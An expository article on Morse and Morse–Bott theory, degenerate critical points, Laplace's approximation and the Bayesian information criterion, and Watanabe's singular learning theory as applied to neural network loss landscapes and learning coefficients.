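# Morse theory, degenerate critical points and singular learning theory of neural networks

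## Morse theory and the quadratic minimum, 1925 to 1978

Morse theory infers the shape of a space from the points where a smooth function on it is stationary. It is named after the American mathematician Marston Morse, who published its first results in 1925. If the function is pictured as the height of a landscape, the stationary points are valley bottoms, passes and summits. The theory assumes that the landscape curves in every direction at each of these points, so a valley bottom is shaped like a bowl rather than a trough or a plain.

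A neural network is a function with a large number d of adjustable parameters, and training is a search for parameter values that make its errors on a set of examples small. The loss function assigns to each setting of the parameters the average error at that setting. We can picture the loss as the altitude of a landscape over a d-dimensional ground whose coordinates are the parameters, with training as a walk downhill. The bowl assumption usually fails in these landscapes. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, describes statistical models whose minima are flat in some directions, or flatter than any bowl. Its results are easiest to understand as corrections to an older calculation that assumes bowl-shaped minima.

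### Critical points and the Morse lemma

Let f be a smooth function of d variables. A critical point of f is a point where all d first derivatives are zero. The second derivatives form a symmetric d × d matrix, the Hessian, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of f along d perpendicular directions. The index of a critical point is the number of negative eigenvalues, or equivalently of independent directions in which f curves downward. A critical point is nondegenerate if none of the eigenvalues is zero, which means the Hessian is invertible; otherwise it is degenerate. A nondegenerate point of index 0 is a local minimum, one of index d is a local maximum, and the rest are saddles. A Morse function is a smooth function whose critical points are all nondegenerate.

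The central local result is the Morse lemma. If p is a nondegenerate critical point of index k, then there are coordinates y₁, …, y_d around p, with p at the origin, in which

f = f(p) − y₁² − … − y_k² + y_{k+1}² + … + y_d².

This equality is exact throughout a neighbourhood of p because the change of coordinates absorbs the cubic and higher terms of the Taylor expansion.

Milnor's proof in *Morse Theory* (1963) uses the hypothesis that the Hessian is invertible when it diagonalizes a quadratic expression. Because the first derivatives vanish at p, one can write f − f(p) as a sum of terms x_i x_j h_ij(x), where the h_ij are smooth functions whose values at p are half the second derivatives. This is like a quadratic form whose coefficients vary with x, and one diagonalizes it as in linear algebra, completing the square in one variable after another. Each step divides by a coefficient and absorbs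 the square root of its size into the new coordinate, so the coefficient must not be zero. An invertible Hessian guarantees a nonzero coefficient at every step, after a linear change of variables if necessary. If the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, the procedure reaches a step where all the remaining coefficients are zero at p, and it cannot continue to the remaining variables.

Nondegenerate critical points are therefore isolated. In the new coordinates, the derivatives of f are ±2y₁, …, ±2y_d, which are all zero only at the origin. So a function whose minima form a curve cannot be a Morse function.

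### How critical points reveal a shape

The standard illustration is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, standing upright on a table. Let f be the height above the table, and let water rise slowly around the torus. The function f has four critical points, and the topology of the submerged part changes only when the water passes one of them.

| Critical point passed | Index | Submerged part afterwards |
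| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest point of the torus | 0 | A disc |
| Bottom of the hole | 1 | A cylinder |
| Top of the hole | 1 | The torus with a disc missing |
| Summit | 2 | The whole torus |

*Morse theory indomitable* (Bott, 1988) condenses Morse's arguments into two statements. If no critical height lies between two water levels, the submerged parts at those levels have the same shape. If the only critical point between them is nondegenerate and has index k, the submerged part gains, up to continuous deformation, a k-dimensional cell, which is a point for k = 0, a line segment for k = 1 and a disc for k = 2.

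The topology of a surface therefore sets a minimum number of critical points for any Morse function on it. The Morse inequalities state that a Morse function on a closed surface has at least as many critical points of index k as the surface has independent k-dimensional holes (its k-th Betti number). The torus has Betti numbers 1, 2 and 1, so any Morse function on it has at least four critical points, even if the torus is dented or stretched.

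A neural network's parameter space is usually ordinary d-dimensional space, which has no holes, so the local part of Morse theory matters more here than the global part.

### Bott's circles of minima

The course text *Generic Smooth Functions* uses a torus lying flat on a table as its example of a height function that is not Morse. The torus touches the table along a whole circle of points, and its highest points form another circle. Each of these points is degenerate, since the height does not change along the circle and the Hessian therefore has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. The degeneracy is mild, because on any cross-section cut across the lowest circle, the height is a function of one variable with a nondegenerate minimum.

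Raoul Bott extended Morse's theory to such cases in 1954, in *Nondegenerate Critical Manifolds*. A Morse–Bott function is one whose critical points form smooth manifolds (isolated points, curves, surfaces and so on) and which has nonzero curvature in every direction normal to them. Bott was interested in the energy of paths on highly symmetric spaces, where symmetry carries one critical path to a whole family of others.

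The Morse–Bott lemma gives the corresponding normal form. Near any point of a critical manifold of dimension k, there are coordinates x₁, …, x_k along the manifold and y₁, …, y_{d−k} across it in which f equals a constant plus or minus the squares of the y's. At a minimum every sign is plus, and f does not depend on the x's, so the minimum is a trough with a level floor and quadratic walls. When the rising water passes a critical manifold, the submerged part gains a family of discs, one for each point of the manifold, instead of a single cell. On the torus lying flat, the lowest circle contributes a ring-shaped strip, and the highest circle contributes a second strip that closes the surface along both edges.

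Many functions fall outside this class too. Milnor draws several examples, including x²y², whose critical points are the two coordinate axes. The axes cross at the origin, so together they are not a manifold, and every second derivative is zero there.

### Why degeneracy looked like an accident

Tilting the torus very slightly from its flat position breaks its two circles of critical points into four isolated, nondegenerate critical points. According to *Generic Smooth Functions*, a perfectly round torus has degenerate critical points only when "up" is one of the two directions parallel to its axis of symmetry.

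This is an instance of a general theorem. Milnor proves that any bounded smooth function f can be approximated arbitrarily closely by a smooth function with no degenerate critical points. On any compact set, the approximation can also match the derivatives of f up to any chosen order. He embeds the space in a larger Euclidean space, with f as the first coordinate, and measures squared distance from a point far away along that axis. Spheres centered on such a distant point are nearly flat, so the suitably rescaled squared distance is nearly f. Its critical points are degenerate only if the far point lies in an exceptional set. By Sard's theorem (a result on the critical values of smooth maps), that set has measure zero, so almost every choice of far point avoids it.

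Mathematicians call such a property generic. Degeneracy still cannot be ignored in a loss function, because noise in the data need not break up a trough. The theorem permits a change by an arbitrary function, but noise can only move the loss within the family of functions that the chosen model produces.

Suppose, for example, that a model with two parameters a and b predicts a·b·x for an input x. If at least one input is nonzero, the model's squared error is a constant plus a positive multiple of (ab − c)², where c is the best-fitting slope. If c is not zero, the minima form the hyperbola ab = c. New data can move this curve by changing c, but no data set breaks it into isolated points. If c is zero, the loss is a positive multiple of a²b² plus a constant, and its minima form Milnor's pair of crossing lines.

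Breaking up the curve requires a term in the loss that depends on the parameters directly, not only through the model's predictions. Bottman, Cooper and Lerario (2023), in *How Regularization Affects the Geometry of Loss Functions*, proved that adding a separate quadratic penalty on each parameter, with generic coefficients, makes the loss of any network with smooth activation functions Morse. They note that without a penalty, the losses of deep nonlinear networks are typically not Morse, and caution that their genericity results for broad classes of functions do not carry over directly to network losses.

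### A quadratic part and a remainder

What can one say near an arbitrary degenerate point? The splitting lemma, due to the French mathematician René Thom, gives a partial answer. Suppose that the Hessian at a critical point p has rank r, meaning that r of its d eigenvalues are nonzero. Then there are coordinates u₁, …, u_r and v₁, …, v_{d−r} around p in which

f = f(p) ± u₁² ± … ± u_r² + g(v₁, …, v_{d−r}),

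where g and all its first and second derivatives vanish at p. If r = d there is no remainder, and this is the Morse lemma. If g is zero throughout a neighbourhood, f is Morse–Bott there. Everything else that can happen at a critical point happens inside g, and the lemma puts hardly any restriction on it.

The function x² + y⁴ is about the simplest case that neither Morse nor Bott covers. Its Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so r = 1 and the remainder is g = y⁴. The origin is its only critical point, so this degenerate minimum is isolated, as nondegenerate critical points always are. The loss rises along the direction of the zero eigenvalue, though more slowly than y² near the origin, so the minimum is not a trough. The Hessian alone cannot show this, because x², x² + y⁴ and x² − y⁴ all have the same Hessian at the origin, although the first has a line of minima, the second a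 single minimum and the third no minimum.

The early Morse theorists knew that degenerate points existed. Whyburn (1929), in *Non-isolated critical points of functions*, pointed out that Morse's conditions allow only finitely many critical points in a bounded region. Morse (1931), in *The Critical Points of a Function of n Variables*, treated critical points of any kind for real analytic functions. He assigned each critical set "type numbers", which count how many ideal critical points of each index the set is equivalent to.

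These numbers depend on the topology of the neighbourhood, so x² + y⁴ counts as one minimum, just like x² + y². This loses nothing for someone studying the shapes of spaces. The finer classification of degenerate points became part of a neighbouring field, singularity theory; according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Morse theory* entry, they do not properly belong to Morse theory. The exponent of y does affect the volume of the region near the minimum, which matters in Bayesian statistics.

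### Laplace's approximation and Schwarz's criterion

A statistician often has to choose between models with different numbers of parameters. A larger model nearly always fits the data better, so fit alone is a poor guide. The Bayesian remedy is to average each model's fit over all its parameter values. Let L(w) be the training loss at parameter w, here the average over n examples of minus the log-probability that the model gives to each, and let φ(w) be the prior density, which expresses what one believed about w beforehand. The evidence for the model is

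Z = ∫ exp(−n L(w)) φ(w) dw,

and the free energy is F = −log Z. A lower free energy means a more probable model, if the models started out equally probable.

When n is large, the integrand is negligible except near the minimum w₀ of L. Laplace's method, which is much older than Morse's lemma, replaces L there by a quadratic bowl. Let h₁, …, h_d be the eigenvalues of the Hessian H at w₀, and v₁, …, v_d the displacements from w₀ along the corresponding directions. Then

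L(w) ≈ L(w₀) + ½(h₁v₁² + … + h_d v_d²).

The integral now splits into d separate Gaussian integrals, and the i-th of them is

∫ exp(−n h_i v²/2) dv = √(2π / (n h_i)).

This step requires an invertible Hessian: if h_i = 0, the right-hand side is infinite. At a nondegenerate minimum every h_i is positive, and multiplying the factors and taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ n L(w₀) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(w₀).

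Only the first two terms grow with n. The curvatures of the bowl and the prior change F by an amount that stays bounded as n grows, so d determines the model's complexity in a large sample.

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, turned this into a rule for choosing the model with the largest value of the maximized log-likelihood minus (d/2) log n. Statisticians call this the Bayesian information criterion. Each parameter lowers the value by ½ log n because the data narrow the parameter down to a range of width proportional to 1/√n. With a million examples, the reduction is about 6.9 per parameter. An earlier criterion by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike subtracted 1 per parameter whatever the sample size, and Schwarz noted that the new rule favors small models more strongly once there are eight or more observations.

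Schwarz's proof bounds the log-likelihood between two quadratic functions, one steeper and one shallower than every curvature at the peak. The shallower one exists only if the smallest curvature is strictly positive. This condition holds because the theorem concerns linear models within an exponential family, a class that includes the normal and Poisson distributions. For these models the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is a covariance matrix, which is positive definite. The criterion is therefore sound for them. Schwarz proved the condition from the structure of the exponential family, so applying the criterion to a neural network means assuming that the condition holds there too.

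If some h_i is zero, the approximation breaks down, but the evidence Z is still finite. The fix is easy for a Morse–Bott trough. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, apply Laplace's method only across the trough and obtain a penalty of (r/2) log n, so only the r curved directions add to the penalty. That count is wrong for x² + y⁴. The integral of exp(−nx²) shrinks like n^(−1/2) and that of exp(−ny⁴) like n^(−1/4), so the free energy grows as ¾ log n. Counting parameters would give log n, and counting nonzero eigenvalues would give ½ log n. The correct multiplier of log n, here ¾, is the learning coefficient in Watanabe's theory.

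## Watanabe's theory of degenerate minima, 1990s to 2013

In the 1990s statisticians found that the loss of a layered network can have zero curvature in some directions at its minimum. The usual cause is a redundant hidden unit. For example, a network with two hidden units might output a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) for an input x, when one unit would be enough to reproduce the true relation between input and output. If a₂ = 0, the second unit contributes nothing, so b₂ can take any value. If b₂ = b₁, the two units are identical, and only the sum a₁ + a₂ matters. In both cases, some parameters can change without affecting the output, and therefore the loss.

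This redundancy makes the Fisher information matrix non-invertible. The matrix is d × d and measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters. If the model predicts an output plus Gaussian noise, the matrix is invertible only when the derivatives of the output with respect to the d parameters are linearly independent functions of x. In the example, they are dependent when a₂ = 0, because the derivative with respect to b₂ is then zero, and when b₂ = b₁, because the derivatives with respect to a₁ and a₂ are then equal. In 1996 the statistician Kenji Fukumizu proved that for networks of this kind with one hidden layer, the matrix is non-invertible exactly when some hidden unit could be removed without changing what the network computes.

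At a parameter that reproduces the true distribution, the Fisher information matrix equals the Hessian of the population loss, so Laplace's approximation fails there if the matrix is not invertible.

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere, and singular otherwise. Linear regression is normally regular. Liam Carroll's exposition *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* lists layered neural networks, mixture models, Boltzmann machines and hidden Markov models among the singular models.

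### Measuring a minimum by its volume

Sumio Watanabe developed a replacement for Laplace's method from the late 1990s onward and collected it in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. The idea is to measure how much room there is near the minimum, whatever its shape. From here on, L_n is the training loss, L is the population loss, w₀ is a minimum of L, and K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) is the excess population loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, weighted by the prior. As ε goes to zero,

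V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens.

For a model with a single parameter w and K = w², the parameters with K ≤ ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If K = w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Dividing ε by 10,000 shortens the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10.

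The same exponent controls the Bayesian evidence. The factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to 1 where K is much smaller than 1/n and negligible where K is much larger. The integral of this factor over the prior is therefore roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) makes this precise by writing the integral as a Laplace transform of the derivative of V.

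### Turning the loss into a product of powers

When K is a product of even powers, w₁^(2k₁) ⋯ w_d^(2k_d), λ is the smallest 1/(2k_j), and m is the number of variables that attain it. For w₁²w₂⁴ the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Up to a constant factor, w₁²w₂⁴ is the excess loss of a network with output w₁(w₂x)², whose one hidden unit squares its input, when the true output is zero. For x²y², the function with two crossing lines of minima, both candidates are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The extra logarithm comes from the long, thin arms of the near-optimal region along the two axes.

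Most losses are not products of powers. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, published in 1964, reduces every analytic function to this case (a function is analytic if it equals its own Taylor series near each point). The theorem supplies a set of coordinate patches and a map w = g(u) from each patch to the parameter space, such that

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d) and |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|,

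where b(u) is never zero. The second expression is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which the map changes volumes. It enters the count because the volume of the region u^(2k) ≤ ε, weighted by u^h, is

∫ u^h du from 0 to ε^(1/(2k)) = ε^((h+1)/(2k)) / (h+1).

In Watanabe's formula, λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all patches and all coordinates with k_j > 0. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain this value.

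For the bowl x² + y², substituting x = st and y = s gives s²(1 + t²), with Jacobian |s|. The factor 1 + t² is never zero, so it does not affect λ. Hence h = 1, k = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which equals d/2, as expected. For x² + y⁴, substituting x = s²t and y = s gives s⁴(1 + t²), with Jacobian s², so λ = (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The remaining patches give no smaller value. This agrees with the ¾ log n found by integrating the function directly.

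### How far the Hessian determines λ

At a nondegenerate minimum, the near-optimal region is an ellipsoid whose width in each of the d directions is proportional to √ε. Its volume shrinks like ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. At a Morse–Bott minimum whose critical manifold has codimension d′, the region is a tube of width proportional to √ε around the manifold, and λ = d′/2. In both cases λ is half the rank of the Hessian, so counting the flat directions is enough to determine it.

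For a general minimum, the splitting lemma separates the part of λ that the Hessian determines. In suitable coordinates K = u₁² + … + u_r² + g(v), where the remainder g has no second-order terms. Since the u's and v's are separate variables, the integral of exp(−nK) factors into two integrals whose logarithms add. Therefore

λ = r/2 + λ(g).

If g is zero throughout a neighbourhood, its integral does not depend on n, and λ(g) = 0. If g is analytic and not identically zero, λ(g) is a positive rational number, as Lin derives from Hironaka's theorem. So λ is at least r/2, with equality exactly when the minimum is Morse–Bott. The second case requires g to be analytic, because the smooth function exp(−1/v²) is not identically zero but its near-optimal volume shrinks more slowly than any power of ε.

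The learning coefficient λ also has an upper bound. Near a minimum, g cannot be negative, so its Taylor series has no third-order terms either, and g is at most a constant times |v|⁴. This gives λ(g) ≤ (d − r)/4 and hence λ ≤ (d + r)/4. In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) proves a bound of this form for networks whose activation functions are powers, with d reduced by the number of symmetry dimensions.

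| K near the origin, d = 2 | Rank r | λ | m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x² + y² (Morse) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x² (Morse–Bott) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| x²y² | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| x²y⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| (x² + y²)⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The last entry belongs to an example in which counting dimensions gives the wrong prediction. Lau and colleagues consider

K = (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴,

which is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at the isolated point (0, 0). A dimension count favors the line, which has one free direction, while the point has none. If the point were a bowl, its λ would be 1. Near the line, K is a positive factor times (w₁ − 1)², so λ is indeed 1/2. Near the origin, however, K is approximately the eighth power of the distance. The region K ≤ ε is approximately a disc of radius ε^(1/8), its area is proportional to ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4.

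The posterior mass near the isolated point at the origin therefore shrinks like n^(−1/4), and the mass near the line shrinks like n^(−1/2). Their ratio grows like n^(1/4), so with enough data nearly all the posterior probability ends up around the isolated point. Lau and colleagues remove the noise in the data to get this clean comparison. In their regression version of the example, the line and the point represent the same function, a constant zero output, so they fit the data equally well.

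### Two theorems about learning

Watanabe's main theorems assume that the n examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the parameter space is compact, that K is analytic and that the prior is positive at the minima. They also assume relatively finite variance, which means that if f is the excess log loss of a parameter on a single example, the average of f is at least a fixed positive multiple of the average of f². According to *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025), all optimal parameters give the same distribution under this condition. The free-energy theorem does not require the model to contain the true distribution.

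Under these conditions the free energy is

F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded in probability.

For a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, which recovers Schwarz's penalty.

It is less obvious why the noise in the training data does not spoil this formula, since the training loss L_n can have minima of quite a different shape from those of L. Hironaka's coordinates help here as well. Write a for u₁^(k₁) ⋯ u_d^(k_d), so that K = a². In these coordinates n(L_n(w) − L_n(w₀)) becomes

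n a² − √n a ξ_n(u),

where ξ_n is a random fluctuation that neither grows nor shrinks with n. Because the signal and the noise share the factor √n a, the noise is moderate wherever the signal is, and it changes F_n only by a bounded amount.

The second theorem concerns prediction. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the model's predictions over the posterior. Let G_n be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to this averaged prediction, a standard measure of how much worse it is than the truth. When the model can represent the truth,

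expected G_n = λ/n + terms smaller than 1/n.

In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), Wei, Murfet and colleagues sketch why λ determines the expected error. Each new example raises the free energy by minus the log-probability the learner gave it. Once the unavoidable randomness of the data is subtracted, the expected error is the difference between successive free energies, λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is about λ/n. With 100,000 examples, a regular model with 1,000 parameters has an expected error of 0.005, while a singular model of the same size with λ = 50 has an expected error of 0.0005.

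The value of λ depends on both the model and the true distribution. The simpler the true distribution is relative to the network, the more units are redundant and the lower λ tends to be.

### Fit against degeneracy

The free-energy formula also applies to a neighbourhood of a single minimum w*, with the local learning coefficient λ(w*) in place of λ. Its leading terms are then n L_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n. The first term grows faster with n, so the posterior eventually concentrates near the most accurate minimum, but a less accurate, more degenerate minimum can hold most of it until n is large.

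The mathematician Daniel Murfet describes a simple case in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview. A model has ten parameters. The loss is a sum of ten squares around its best minimum, so λ = 5, and a sum of eight squares around a slightly worse one, so λ = 4. If the losses at the two minima differ by 0.001, then at n = 1,000 the better fit lowers the free energy by 1 and the smaller λ lowers it by log n, about 6.9, so the posterior puts more weight on the worse but more degenerate minimum. At n = 100,000 the reductions are 100 and 11.5, so the posterior puts more weight on the best minimum. The two effects balance near n = 9,100.

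The bounded terms can shift this crossing point. Murfet warns that nobody knows the lower-order terms in general, so the formula alone cannot guarantee that such jumps happen in real systems.

The formula requires λ, which depends on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, published in 2013, can be computed without knowing λ. It averages n L_n(w) over a posterior in which the log-likelihood is multiplied by 1/log n. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) proves that this average agrees with the free energy up to and including the λ log n term.

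### Do low values of λ explain generalization?

Joar Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (November 2023) that these theorems do not explain why neural networks generalize. He set aside the common complaint that networks learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating, because the two behave similarly in experiments. Murfet, more cautious, told AXRP that the step from one to the other has no rigorous justification yet. Skalse's own objections were that the theorems describe the limit of unlimited data, where classical theory already explains generalization, and that a low λ need not go with a simple function. He called the generalization theorem "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because it guarantees good predictions only relative to the prior built into the model.

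His example was a model with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two others, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse claimed that, after the single data point (1, 1), λ would be lower at x⁴ than at simpler solutions. This claim is mistaken because the five coefficients use separate parameters, so their contributions to λ add, and each contributes 1/2 whether or not its true value is zero. Every polynomial in the model therefore has λ = 5/2. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant function 1 and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favors the simpler function.

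The general point still holds for a model that predicts (1 + b³)x. The function x corresponds to b = 0, where K is proportional to b⁶ and λ = 1/6. The zero function corresponds to b = −1, where λ = 1/2. By this measure, the zero function is more complex than x, purely because of how the model uses b.

Replying to Skalse, Murfet agreed that such models exist. In his account, λ measures the complexity of representing a distribution with a given model's parameters, so it differs from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. He then separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all, given that Schwarz's criterion would penalize it heavily. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on real data. Murfet thought the theory came close to answering the first question but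 conceded that it was far from answering the second, which Skalse said was exactly his criticism.

Murfet still saw progress on the second question. A single parameter drawn from the posterior resembles a trained network more than a Bayesian average does, and its expected loss is approximately L(w₀) + (λ + ν)/n. Here ν is the singular fluctuation, a second coefficient that reflects how much predictions vary across the posterior. The question then becomes why L(w₀), λ and ν are low for networks trained on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reduction was not trivial, but preferred to study the map from parameters to functions directly. His explanation is that simple functions occupy exponentially more of a neural network's parameter space than complicated ones.

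If a network with four hidden units is fitted to data generated by a network with three, the spare unit creates extra degeneracy and lowers λ. Networks are therefore biased toward functions that smaller networks can express. This bias helps with real problems only if small networks describe the world well, which no theorem about λ can establish. The theory thus seems to explain how a large model can be effectively small, but not why the functions it is biased toward are so often the right ones.

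The reliance on large n is a separate difficulty. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the predictions are exact for sufficiently large n, but warns that in high dimensions the errors at finite n could be enormous. The theorems also require the degeneracy to be exact. Adding a slight curvature to an earlier example gives x² + y⁴ + 0.001y², which has a nondegenerate minimum with λ = 1. But the new term is larger than y⁴ only where y² is below 0.001, and the posterior does not narrow to that range until n is around a million. With much less data, the free energy grows as though λ were still 3/4, so the degenerate description is the useful one even though λ = 1 in the limit.

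### Computing λ exactly

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them is usually impractical. Kurumadani (2024) notes in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* that there is still no broadly applicable way to calculate λ, but gives a formula that works at many of the points where the set of optimal parameters is smooth. Since λ for the whole model is the smallest local value, each value the formula gives is an upper bound on it.

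Exact values of λ and m are known for some families of models. Aoyagi gives them for deep linear networks, which can have any number of layers but no nonlinear units, and extends the analysis to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged). Suppose a deep linear network has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the true map is a matrix of rank 5, and one hidden layer has exactly five units. The weights then contribute 5 × (100 + 100 − 5)/2 = 487.5 to λ, regardless of the number of layers or the width of the other hidden layers. The output biases add 50, so λ = 537.5. A regular linear model that fits all 10,000 entries of the matrix and the same biases has λ = 5,050.

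In 2026 Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara published the first deterministic algorithm that finds the local λ of any polynomial in two variables (*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*). They applied it to small networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer, and found that adding layers can lower λ. Graziani found that the set of functions a network with power activations can express may have a singular point where λ keeps its ordinary value, because λ falls only if the rank drops at some parameter that produces the function. For nonlinear networks of practical size, researchers still have to estimate λ by sampling.

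## Testing and measuring degeneracy in deep networks, 2018 to 2026

Counting parameters and data points is often enough to prove that a network's minima are degenerate, and sampling can estimate how degenerate they are. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) considered a network with smooth activation functions, one output per example, and more parameters (d) than data points (n). Cooper proved that the parameter settings with zero squared error usually form a smooth manifold of dimension d − n. With a million parameters and 10,000 examples, the manifold has dimension 990,000. The minima are then not isolated, so the training loss is not a Morse function.

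The argument treats each example as one equation. Let e(w) be the vector of the network's n errors, each an output minus a label. The loss is |e(w)|², which is zero exactly where e(w) = 0. Let J be the Jacobian of e, the n × d matrix of its first derivatives. If J has rank n wherever e(w) = 0, then by the implicit function theorem the zero-loss set is either empty or a smooth manifold of dimension d − n. By Sard's theorem, the rank condition fails only for a set of label vectors of measure zero, so an arbitrarily small change to the labels restores it. Milnor used Sard's theorem to produce Morse functions, but changing only the labels typically leaves a manifold of minima.

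With b outputs per example, the zero-loss set has dimension d − bn. Cooper showed that this set is not empty if the last hidden layer has at least n units and the activation function belongs to a class of smooth functions resembling ReLU. The theorem does not cover ReLU itself, which is not smooth at zero, or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which cannot reach zero at finite weights.

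The degeneracy is of Bott's mild kind wherever J has full rank. The Hessian of |e|² is 2JᵀJ plus terms that each have an error as a factor. These terms vanish on the zero-loss set, leaving 2JᵀJ, which has the same rank as J. The Hessian therefore has n positive eigenvalues and d − n zero eigenvalues. Since the manifold has dimension d − n, the loss curves upward in every normal direction. This fits earlier measurements that Cooper cites, in which most Hessian eigenvalues of small trained networks were close to zero.

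### A network with two weights

The earlier two-parameter model f(x) = abx, trained on the single input x = 1, shows both the typical case and the exception. Here d = 2 and n = 1, so the minima should form a curve. The Jacobian is (b, a), which has rank 1 everywhere except at the origin.

If the label is 1, the loss is (ab − 1)² and its minima form the hyperbola ab = 1. The curvature is zero along the hyperbola and 2(a² + b²) across it, so the loss is Morse–Bott there, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The only other critical point is a nondegenerate saddle at the origin.

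If the label is 0, the loss is (ab)², which is the earlier example x²y². The value of λ is still 1/2, but m = 2 where the two lines of minima cross, which is where the Jacobian vanishes. For a million examples, the leading part of the free energy penalty is 6.9 on the hyperbola and about 4.3 at the crossing, because a multiplicity of 2 subtracts log log n.

The hyperbola also shows why curvature alone is a poor measure of flatness. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. The curvature across the trough is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second, but λ is 1/2 at both. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, cite this invariance as an advantage of the local learning coefficient (LLC) over measures based on Hessian eigenvalues.

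### Critical points that are not troughs

Deeper networks have critical points that are neither Morse nor Morse–Bott. Cooper (2020), in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, studied fully connected networks with at least four layers of weights and a smooth activation function that is zero at zero. A single-output network of this kind gives the same output for every input if its last weight matrix and two earlier ones are zero, its hidden biases are zero from the first of these three layers onward, and its output bias is the average label.

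An input can affect the output only through all three zero matrices. A second derivative involves changes to at most two parameters, so at least one matrix stays zero and the output still doesn't depend on the input. Two small changes together can shift all the outputs by the same amount, but this has no second-order effect on the loss because the errors already average to zero. Every second derivative of the loss is therefore zero except the one for the output bias, so the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and d − 1 zero eigenvalues.

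A Morse–Bott function with that Hessian would have a local minimum there. These points are generally not minima, since changing several matrices at once usually lowers the loss by letting the network use its inputs. The loss is therefore not Morse–Bott over the whole parameter space.

A network that has fitted its data is not at one of these points. Still, Cooper knew of no proof that gradient descent avoids them, because the usual guarantee that it escapes a saddle requires a direction of negative curvature. Gradient flow can converge to a degenerate saddle, as it does on x³ + y³, where every path starting with positive x and y converges to the origin.

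*Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) studies networks whose global minima form several branches. With enough samples, the loss is Morse–Bott at most points of some branches and provably not Morse–Bott on others. In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (2026), Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues studied deep networks whose activation is a sufficiently high power. They showed that the Jacobian falls below its usual rank exactly where some hidden unit is inactive or duplicates another. Fukumizu had found a similar result for the information matrix of networks with one hidden layer.

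### Does a small penalty restore Morse theory?

Practitioners usually add weight decay, a small multiple ε of the sum of squared weights, to the loss, and this small change might remove the degeneracy. Bottman and colleagues proved that generic penalties make the loss Morse when each parameter has its own penalty strength.

Weight decay uses one strength for all the weights, and the same work proves that it does not make the loss Morse for wide linear networks. Rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next matrix changes neither the network's function nor the sum of squared weights, so the minima still form continuous families. Bottman and colleagues conjectured that weight decay does make the loss Morse for nonlinear networks with enough data, because a nonlinear activation should break the rotational symmetry. The conjecture appears to be still open in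 late 2026. With another proposed penalty, the product of the layers' squared norms, the loss of a deep network is not even Morse–Bott, because the penalty is itself flat to second order at Cooper's critical points.

Even where a penalty succeeds, the change can be too small to matter. Add weight decay to the two-weight example:

(ab − 1)² + ε(a² + b²).

For 0 < ε < 1, two isolated minima, at a = b = ±√(1 − ε), replace the hyperbola of minima. At each, the Hessian has 2 on the diagonal and 2 − 4ε off it, so its eigenvalues are 4 − 4ε across the old trough and 4ε along it. The function is now Morse, and λ has risen from 1/2 to 1.

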